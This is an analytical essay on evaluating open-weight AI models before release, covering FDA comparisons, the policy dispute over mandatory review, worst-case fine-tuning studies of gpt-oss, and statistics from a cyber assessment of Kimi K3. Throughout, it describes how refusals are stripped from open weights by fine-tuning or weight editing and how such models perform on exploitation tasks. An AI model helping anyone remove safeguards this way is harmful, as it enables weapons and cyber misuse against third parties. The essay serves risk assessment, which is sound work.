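Drug trials look for danger too, and early evidence is also poor at finding it. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 new cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), and the first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. This record is closer to AI testing than evidence on whether drugs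 help patients. But the FDA could collect reports of side effects and change the label, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it.

The FDA also knows which product those reports describe. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that drugs usually have a stable chemical composition, while AI systems can change through updates and retraining. The developer of a hosted model controls those changes and can test each new version, but anyone who downloads open weights can modify them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks developers to assess the range of variants that others could make, including compressed models and merges with other models. A few days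 of testing can cover only a small part of that range.

The harm from a drug falls mainly on the patients who take it, who may accept the risk for a chance of living longer, while misuse of a model harms other people. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Because the people who gain from a release are often not the people it endangers, the case for acting early on test results is weaker for models than for drugs, though this does not make the results less reliable.

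An irreversible release also makes bad news harder to handle. When confirmatory trials of cancer drugs failed, doctors prescribed those drugs less. A report that a public model is unusually good at writing malware may lead some people to stop using it and others to download it.

A model with open weights is easier to study than a drug. Repeating a drug trial takes patients, money and often years. Anyone with suitable computers can rerun an AI test on the same weights and examine the model's internal workings, without the developer's permission. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval* notes that approval can make a drug harder to study, because recruiting patients for trials becomes more difficult. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, lets more people study it. Their work comes too late to inform the release decision, but it can correct a mistaken assessment much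 sooner than a second drug trial could.

### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

Even with better evidence, someone would have to decide whether it was good enough to justify releasing the model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether a regulator could make that decision for the most advanced models. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator decides from the results whether the company may go ahead. The need for permission leads companies to test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because they want approval for their future drugs.

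Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that AI does not yet meet. The FDA regulates an identifiable molecule, and it knows who is testing it because companies must register a drug before they study it in people. It also knows most of what can go wrong. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. After approval, doctors, insurers and courts help control how people use the drug.

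The FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. An AI product is harder to define, because fine-tuning a model or connecting it to new tools can change its risks. A regulator would have to decide when a modified model needs new approval and whether evidence about one version applies to another.

Some possible harms have never happened, and nobody can give them a meaningful probability. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests run before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in American house prices.

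AI oversight also has few staff. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had about 30 staff in spring 2026, according to a think-tank estimate in Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). A developer could also train a model in secret or move to a country with looser rules, although the largest training runs need so much computing power that data-centre operators might notice them.

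Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs were effective until 1962. AI regulation could also start with lighter rules, such as registering models and reporting incidents, and become stricter as tests improve. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter suggested that governments may find AI rules easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make experimenting with them less risky.

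This gradual approach suits hosted models better than open ones. Drug regulation began with the power to remove products from sale, but no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Repealing a bad rule would not undo a release that the rule had allowed. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a related problem, that the most severe harms may leave conditions that are hard to escape.

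### The 2026 dispute over FDA-style review

The White House briefly considered the idea in May 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would hold back some new models until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Federal News Network reports that officials were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could quickly find and exploit old flaws in widely used software. Hassett's standard was stricter than that of the FDA, which approves a drug when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks.

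The administration soon retreated. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, said it aimed to support innovation rather than bureaucracy. The order that President Trump signed in June made testing voluntary. In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro rejects the comparison with drugs altogether. Castro considers models information products, closer to software or speech, and notes that American law generally punishes harmful speech after publication instead of requiring permission first. Castro also argues that government review would be slow, that officials could use it against companies they disliked, and that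 open-weight models from other countries would still be available online. Castro instead recommends fixing the insecure software that attackers already exploit and giving CAISI more money for voluntary testing.

The Cato Institute also opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the current American arrangement worse in some respects. A system set up by Congress would have to give public reasons for its decisions and let companies appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately to get its models back on the market. Cato wants Congress to write clear rules that cover only significant risks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) supports the complaint about secrecy, reporting that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by the time of the September report.

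Sexton, writing for Third Way, draws the opposite conclusion from the same events and calls for mandatory vetting. The United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before the public can use them, but a developer can walk away from voluntary AI testing at any time. Sexton would have either CAISI or licensed private auditors examine each frontier model, and would raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. Sexton admits that a government agency may be slow and open to political pressure, and that auditors who depend on AI companies for their income may approve models too readily.

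Most of this dispute concerns hosted models. Castro's point about foreign models applies most directly to open weights, since American rules would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another one achieves little. The argument is weaker for a model that is more capable than any already available. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, so keeping the most capable models' weights private may give defenders some months to prepare.

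The comparison with speech also fits published weights better than a hosted service, because nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights or of a book. But punishing misuse afterwards works only if the authorities can find the person responsible, and it does little for the victims of a very large attack.

Delay and political interference are harmful whether a model is hosted or released as open weights. But a developer that publishes weights too soon cannot take them back, whereas it can still publish after waiting too long. Sexton wants decisions to be "reversible to whatever extent possible", and for open weights only a decision to wait meets that condition. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service. It does not settle who should judge the evidence, but Cato's case for published standards and a right of appeal applies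 to whoever does.

### What carries over from the drug record

The failure rates of cancer drugs cannot serve as estimates for AI because they measure how well particular surrogates predicted particular benefits. A comparable figure for AI would require counting the early assessments that later tests overturned.

The incentives are more similar. Follow-up tends to slow down once a product is on the market. The late-starting confirmatory trials in Tibau and colleagues' study are one example. Carpenter and Ezell cite another, from a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years after approval, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research.

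Drug testing is delayed partly because patients are hard to recruit, a problem that AI testing does not have. But like a drug company, an AI developer has less to gain from further testing once its product is public, and its staff may already be working on the next model. A drug company still needs the FDA's goodwill for its next product, while most open-weight developers do not depend on a regulator in this way.

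*Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (2025) found that withdrawals of cancer indications have become faster, although its figures do not yet include the slowest recent cases.

Deadlines before approval may also lead to safety problems. Carpenter led a study of 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, when the agency was working under review deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that 14% of the drugs approved within two months of the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA disputed the finding and said its own figures showed no statistically significant difference in withdrawals. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The drugs approved near the deadline may have been harder to judge in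 the first place.

The 2022 drug reform was meant to start follow-up early. Before publishing the weights, an open-weight developer could similarly arrange and pay for the longer evaluation and give the testers the model.

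## Choosing what to test in the days available

Whatever follow-up a developer arranges, testers need to spend the days before release on the tests most likely to change the decision. Even in a month, they won't have time for most of the tests they would like to run. Their choices are easier to defend if they make them in a fixed order and write them down before seeing any results.

### The order of work

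1. State the claim that the release decision needs. Nobody can test whether a model is "safe" in general. A testable claim names a harm, a kind of misuser and a comparison. For example, the claim might be that this model, with its refusals removed, would help a novice make a known biological weapon no more than existing open-weight models do.

2. Name the harms that nobody could undo. A model that flatters its users does damage, but a better model can gradually replace it. Nothing reverses a deliberate epidemic or a destructive attack on a hospital network, so biological, chemical and cyber misuse come first when time is short.

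3. Identify who could misuse the weights and with what resources. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing misusers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants testers to fix these assumptions in advance, as medical researchers fix their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a developer could explain away a bad result by deciding afterwards that the misuser was unrealistic.

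4. Pick tests whose results could change the decision. OpenAI, for example, has stopped reporting how its models do on high-school hacking puzzles, because the puzzles are now too easy to indicate risk. A test that every current model fails can still be worth running if a pass would stop the release.

5. Fix the comparison models and the stopping rules. Each model should get the same tools, number of attempts and computing budget, or testers may try harder with the model they suspect. They should also agree which result would end testing early and go straight to the developer.

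6. Record what the plan leaves out, and which claims nobody can make as a result. The record should also identify the exact version tested. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI recommend in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers retest after any material change to the training, the tools or the way they release the model.

### What others could make of the model

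The simplest safety test is to ask a model questions and grade its answers. This shows roughly what users will get from a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it shows only what they will get if they don't modify it. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore treat such results as a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Users can train refusals away, so a model that refuses a question during testing may later give someone else a good answer to it.

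In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous capability a model's refusals hide. They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They used harmless multiple-choice questions to measure each model's knowledge of subjects relevant to weapons, and a separate set of dangerous requests to measure how often it complied. They then multiplied the model's accuracy on the questions by its compliance rate to estimate its "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between this score with the safeguards in place and without them.

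With safeguards, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Without the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while the models' knowledge hardly changed. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

These figures show why the gap widens with size. At 5% compliance, a smaller model with 55% accuracy scores 0.03 and a larger one with 85% accuracy scores 0.04, so they look about equally safe. At 95% compliance they score 0.52 and 0.81, because refusals no longer hide the larger model's greater accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen models.

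The score is a rough proxy because a model may not answer dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, and because choosing the right answer from four is much easier than guiding someone through an attack. The pattern also comes from two model families with fairly weak safeguards, so it may not hold for other models.

In the same study, removing refusals by fine-tuning lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while editing the weights directly to suppress refusals left quality about the same. A tester who tries only one method could therefore mistake damage caused by that method for a limit of the original model.

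*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers publish results both with and without safeguards. When it was written, Meta had given only a general assurance about weapons risks from Llama 3.1, Alibaba had reported basic tests of Qwen 2.5 with its safeguards on, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1. Results with safeguards on are still useful for an open-weight model, because many people will never modify it.

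In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer acts as a capable misuser would and trains a private copy of the model to be as good as possible at a harmful task, usually with tools such as a web browser. Testers then compare the original model, a version that no longer refuses, and a version with the specialist training. If the score jumps once refusals are removed, the model already had the ability but was refusing to use it. If the score jumps only after the specialist training, a misuser would need data and expertise to get the same result. Even the highest score is not an upper limit, since someone else might train the model better.

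### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before publishing gpt-oss-120b and documented it unusually well. The company had planned to release the model in July 2025 but postponed it for more safety tests without setting a new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's explanation: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

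In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) consider misuse by a person or group that has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate such misuse, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding the results it should produce more often.

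The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on cybersecurity puzzles. They did not train a version to speed up AI research, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from a worrying level in that area.

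The comparison models were o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The table combines the results with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

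| Biology test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Practical knowledge rarely written down | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for experts' consensus | Between the two | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert; 54% for experts' consensus | Below both | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
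| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Clearly better than all three |

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 ranks first on practical knowledge too, but the version of gpt-oss tested there was slightly different. SecureBio ran four more biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

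Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but they fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and in the main tests the other models had no browser. Someone intent on misuse could have improved those models too, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

Specialist training made little difference in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder, professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain, and stayed about three points below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack unaided. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably expose an attacker on a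 live system.

The biology score had improved mainly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use a browser. The model had never refused cybersecurity tasks, and browsing seldom helped with them. Most of its failures on these tasks were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. That suggests a limit on what this kind of training could add in 2025, but the training data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers used fairly simple tools.

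OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field and would add little to the biological risk from existing open models. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each added little.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training on finding errors in lab procedures and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that no model could have seen online. It declined to use more elaborate agent software in every test, or to estimate what someone could do by combining a hosted model with an open one that answers whatever the hosted model refuses.

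METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI considered only changes that it could make within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR did not judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to an unpublished draft from its review, but it did not change its conclusions.

Much of the biology judgment depended on ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts' baseline. METR therefore asked for further checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' performance, and OpenAI fixed the problem and reran the models. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something the other tests missed.

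METR also asked what score would have made OpenAI classify the model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see the model's scores but not which score would have changed its classification. A developer that wants others to trust its stopping rules needs to publish them, or at least show them to the reviewers before testing starts.

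The comparison models also changed during the study. OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1 as its main open-weight comparison, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when their developers released them. The additions made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance over existing open-weight models, but they were reasonable because people seeking to misuse a model could download those too. Testers can avoid suspicion that they chose comparisons to favor release by committing in advance to a rule instead of a list, such as using the two strongest open-weight models available a week before the decision.

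In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's approach as a moving target, tied to internal rules and without outside oversight. The reviewers improved the study but had no power over the release. Özcan and colleagues also note that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's study had gaps, but it gave outsiders much more to examine than those releases did.

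### What later studies add

The comparison models in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, such as o3 and Kimi K2, are now far out of date, so a developer planning a release today cannot use them to measure the risk the public already faces. Later studies of modified open-weight models are narrower or smaller than OpenAI's.

In April 2026, researchers from Constellation, Brown University and other institutions reported tests of Kimi K2.5. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, the model had abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas open to misuse, but it refused far fewer requests related to weapons. The researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning the model with less than $500 of computing. Their test is a much better guide to what a small group could do than OpenAI's scenario of a misuser with a million-dollar budget.

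*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) covers models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. The researchers assumed that someone misusing a model would fine-tune its weights on public data or extract information from its internal workings. Developers of these models sometimes leave dangerous material out of the training data, but the researchers reported that fine-tuning could quickly restore the missing knowledge in some cases.

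Filtering training data has had mixed results in text models. It worked well for the UK AI Security Institute, but Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect in gpt-oss, which did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on twice as much biological material. Developers who rely on filtering should therefore test whether fine-tuning brings back the filtered knowledge.

More recent cybersecurity tests have better comparison models but no specialist training. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models from four to seven months earlier. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so their true abilities may be somewhat higher. How much specialist training could add to a 2026 model is still unknown, and OpenAI's finding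 that it adds little in cybersecurity may no longer hold.

### Who could misuse the weights

Critics of worst-case tests can object that few people have OpenAI's training system or a million dollars to spend on computing. Concordia AI and Z.AI divide potential misusers into four tiers, and the last column of the table gives a test that would represent each tier.

| Tier | What they can do | Test that represents them |
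|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model as it is, with published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools | The released model with known jailbreaks |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine | The model with its refusals removed |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it | Specialist training with better tools |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data and computing comparable to a developer's | Specialist training at the developer's own scale |

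The tiers do not act alone, which weakens the objection. A professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. For refusals, then, the relevant question is whether anyone with the skill will share a modified copy, and people do. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of such copies of gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

Specialist training is different because a state or criminal group that spent heavily on a better hacking model would have reason to keep it private. The largest models are also expensive to run, and Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that this concentrates the risk from those models among well-resourced actors. Cost is less of a barrier with smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single high-end chip.

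A company could also spread a dangerous ability by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively and publishes the new weights. OpenAI's study did not cover this possibility because it assumed that anyone misusing the model would have limited resources.

Worst-case tests are most useful when the result is low. If a strong team with good data cannot make the model dangerous, weaker misusers probably cannot either. A high result is harder to interpret, so testers should report how much of it came from removing refusals, which one person can do once and share with everyone, and how much depended on resources that few people have.

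### Five days with hosted access

Testers sometimes get a few days with a hosted model before its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, five working days after the hosted release. The two institutes ran one set of software-exploitation tasks and one simulated attack on a company network. Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run.

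A five-day plan could use six people: two for cybersecurity, two for biology, one to run the software, and one to lead and write. On the first day, they write down the claim, the comparison models and the stopping rules, and check that the hosted service can handle the load. They run the tests over the next three days, reading the transcripts as they go, and write the report on the fifth.

Cybersecurity tests should take most of the time, because relying on hosted access limits them less than other tests. Refusals barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open models, and repeated attempts got past the few refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's settings are reasonable to copy. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, and ten attempts at a simulated network attack, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

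Together these come to at most 1.9 billion tokens per model. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens in the network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the short tasks cost the same per token, the whole set would cost about $1,600 with either Claude model, $860 with GLM-5.2 and $22 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In biology, the team can ask harmless questions about laboratory problems, which models seldom refuse, and give the model a web browser. This recovers part of what OpenAI gained by fine-tuning. The team drops direct questions about weapons if the model refuses them, since it would learn almost nothing about the weights from a refusal. It also drops all fine-tuning, any study of the model's internal workings, and new tests of human experts.

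The planned tests can provide evidence that the hosted model has at least a certain level of ability. That may justify delaying release, because people with the same weights could match the result. The team cannot use a low score to judge what others could get the model to do, how long its safeguards would last or how much biological risk it adds. The team also needs the developer to confirm that the hosted model uses the weights planned for release.

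### Twenty working days with the weights

The European code gives the example of twenty working days, which is enough for a modest worst-case test if the developer hands over the weights at the start. A team of nine could include three people for fine-tuning, two for cybersecurity, two for biology, one to run the machines and one to lead.

- On days 1 to 5, the team fixes its plan, sends it to outside reviewers and runs the five-day tests on its own machines.
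- On days 6 to 9, it removes the refusals by two different methods and repeats the tests, now including the dangerous questions.
- On days 10 to 15, it gives the model specialist training in one field, chosen because the earlier results came closest to the agreed threshold. It trains the strongest open-weight rival in the same way, which OpenAI did not do.
- On days 16 to 20, it repeats any doubtful tests, answers the reviewers and writes the report.

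The reviewers have to see the plan in the first week. OpenAI allowed up to 14 working days to carry out recommendations, and a reviewer who finds a serious flaw on day 15 of this schedule would be too late.

The plan drops specialist training in the other fields, most combinations with other models, and trials with human volunteers. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial alone took eight weeks. Without volunteer trials, the team cannot tell whether the model would help a novice succeed in a real laboratory. The remaining tests show what a skilled developer could get from the weights and, in one field, roughly what a small professional team could.

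The estimates below assume $1,000 per person per day and $3 per hour for each high-end chip. Actual salaries and prices vary widely.

| | Five days, hosted access | Twenty working days, with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 person-days, $30,000 | 180 person-days, $180,000 |
| Computing | Up to 5.6 billion tokens across the new model, one open-weight rival and one hosted model, about $3,300 | Two machines with eight chips each for four weeks, about $32,000, plus about $1,600 for the hosted comparison |
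| Highest tier covered | Ordinary users, in part | Skilled developers, and professional teams in one field |

Staff account for most of the cost of both plans, so free computing from the developer does not remove testers' main constraint. The longer plan is also limited by model size. Dombrowski and colleagues' software can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one eight-chip machine. They had to use a compressed copy of the largest Llama model, and a team testing another model above that limit would need to do the same or rent more machines.

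Neither plan reaches the well-resourced tier. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 million buys about 333,000 chip-hours, roughly 31 times what the longer plan uses. For that tier, outside testers depend on the developer to do the fine-tuning, as OpenAI did, and to let them check the method and thresholds.

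## How much a short test can show, worked through on Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 with roughly the access that the five-day plan assumes. They published their preliminary assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot opened the hosted model. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. In the four days between the assessment and the release, anyone judging K3 had only a handful of test results.

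Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. That is more than twenty times the size of gpt-oss-120b, so few people can run K3 on their own machines. Hosting companies can run it, and Moonshot's licence lets other organisations run the model on their own infrastructure, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

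### What the institutes measured

UK AISI and CAISI ran two tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It tests whether a model can build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Models earn partial credit for stages such as crashing the program or reading memory that should be off limits. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

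The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

The table gives the results. The decimal figures for ExploitBench come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

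| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score, with partial credit | 32.2% | 76.2% on average | 24.4% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best | Not stated |

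K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. For the US models, the testers switched off the safeguards that surround the model to measure its full ability. The table therefore compares what K3 will do for any user with what the US models could do for someone who had got past those safeguards. For an ordinary criminal, the practical gap between K3 and the US models is smaller than the gap in their scores.

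The institutes did not name the US models, as *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) pointed out the day after publication. Without the names, outsiders cannot rerun the comparison or tell whether the average combines one very strong model and one weaker one.

The institutes also placed K3 on a scale that combines results from many cybersecurity tests. On this scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves 10% of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 9), a model 400 points higher would solve about 53% (odds of 10 to 9). K3's position is based entirely on ExploitBench, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run. The other models' positions are based on more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity, so K3's is less certain.

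### No successes in 41 tries

K3 never reached arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, but its true success rate could still be above zero. If K3 could succeed on 5% of flaws like these, it would have a 95% chance of failing on any one flaw and about a 12% chance (0.95⁴¹) of failing on all 41, which would be slightly lucky but not remarkable.

Statisticians usually rule out a success rate if it would produce a result like this one, with no successes in 41 trials, less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out is the value of p for which (1 − p)^41 = 0.05, which is about 7%. So the result leaves open any rate from zero to about 7%, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

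The same formula gives the number of trials, all of them failures, that testers would need to rule out smaller rates.

| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed in a row |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A low success rate matters if an attacker can try many targets. Someone who uses a model with a 1% success rate on 500 flaws can expect about five working attacks.

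Testers can't get 299 independent trials by repeating ExploitBench. Eight runs of each task would give 328 results, but a model that fails to exploit a flaw once will probably fail again, so repeats add much less information than new flaws would. All 41 flaws are also in V8, so the 7% limit applies only to V8 flaws that somebody has already found and given to the model. K3 might do better against badly maintained office software, or worse if it had to find the flaw first.

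The comparison with the US models is more reliable. If K3 were as good as models that average 20 of the 41, bad luck could not plausibly leave it with none. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. Their ExploitBench scores are only eight percentage points apart, and if the scores were simple shares of 41 tasks, each would have a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. The true margins are probably narrower, since both models faced the same flaws and earned partial credit. K3 also got further than GLM-5.2 in the network test, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its lead.

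### One success in ten

K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. K3 could therefore succeed as rarely as once in several hundred attempts or as often as almost every other time. If the testers had run 100 attempts and seen ten successes, the interval would have narrowed to about 5% to 18%.

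Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small groups, shows whether K3 was clearly worse than the two best US models. K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts, and the better US model succeeded in seven of ten. If those two models were equally good, chance would divide their eight successes at least this unevenly about 2% of the time, which is a clear difference by the usual 5% convention. For the other US model, which had six successes, the figure is about 6%, just above that threshold.

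A single attempt separates those two verdicts, so neither deserves much weight alone. Pooling the two US models gives 13 successes in 20 and lowers the figure for K3 to about 0.7%. That slightly overstates the case, because these two were the top scorers among several models and may have been lucky. The average number of steps is better evidence because it uses every attempt, not just the complete ones. If K3 averaged step 17 and finished once, its other nine attempts averaged about step 15, roughly halfway.

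People who misuse a model can also try more than once. At a success rate of 10%, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.9^20, or 12%, so at least one succeeds 88% of the time. At the $85 per attempt that AISI estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, 20 attempts would cost $1,700. But the 10% is uncertain. If the rate were 0.3%, at least one of the 20 attempts would succeed about 5% of the time, and if it were 45%, at least one would almost always succeed.

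The calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't affect the next attempt. This is reasonable in the simulation, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, a clumsy first attempt could lead the security team to block the rest. An attacker could avoid this by trying 20 different companies, though some would lack the weaknesses that the testers built into their network.

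### How far a clean result should move a judgment

A developer about to publish a model's weights wants to know how likely the model is to be dangerous. Working that out from a test result also requires estimates of how likely danger seemed before the test and how often the test misses it. The following numbers are invented to show how to combine these estimates with the test result.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test catches 55% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others.

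| | Test raises an alarm | Test finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Other models | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 models that pass, 45 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 5%. That is useful, but a developer who would not have published at 10% may still hesitate at 5%, since nobody can take the weights back. An alarm changes the estimate much more, raising it from 10% to 55%.

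The next table shows the remaining chance of danger after a clean result, for other starting points and better tests. The false alarm rate stays at 5%.

| Chance of danger before the test | Test catches 55% | Test catches 80% | Test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 32% | 17% | 5% |

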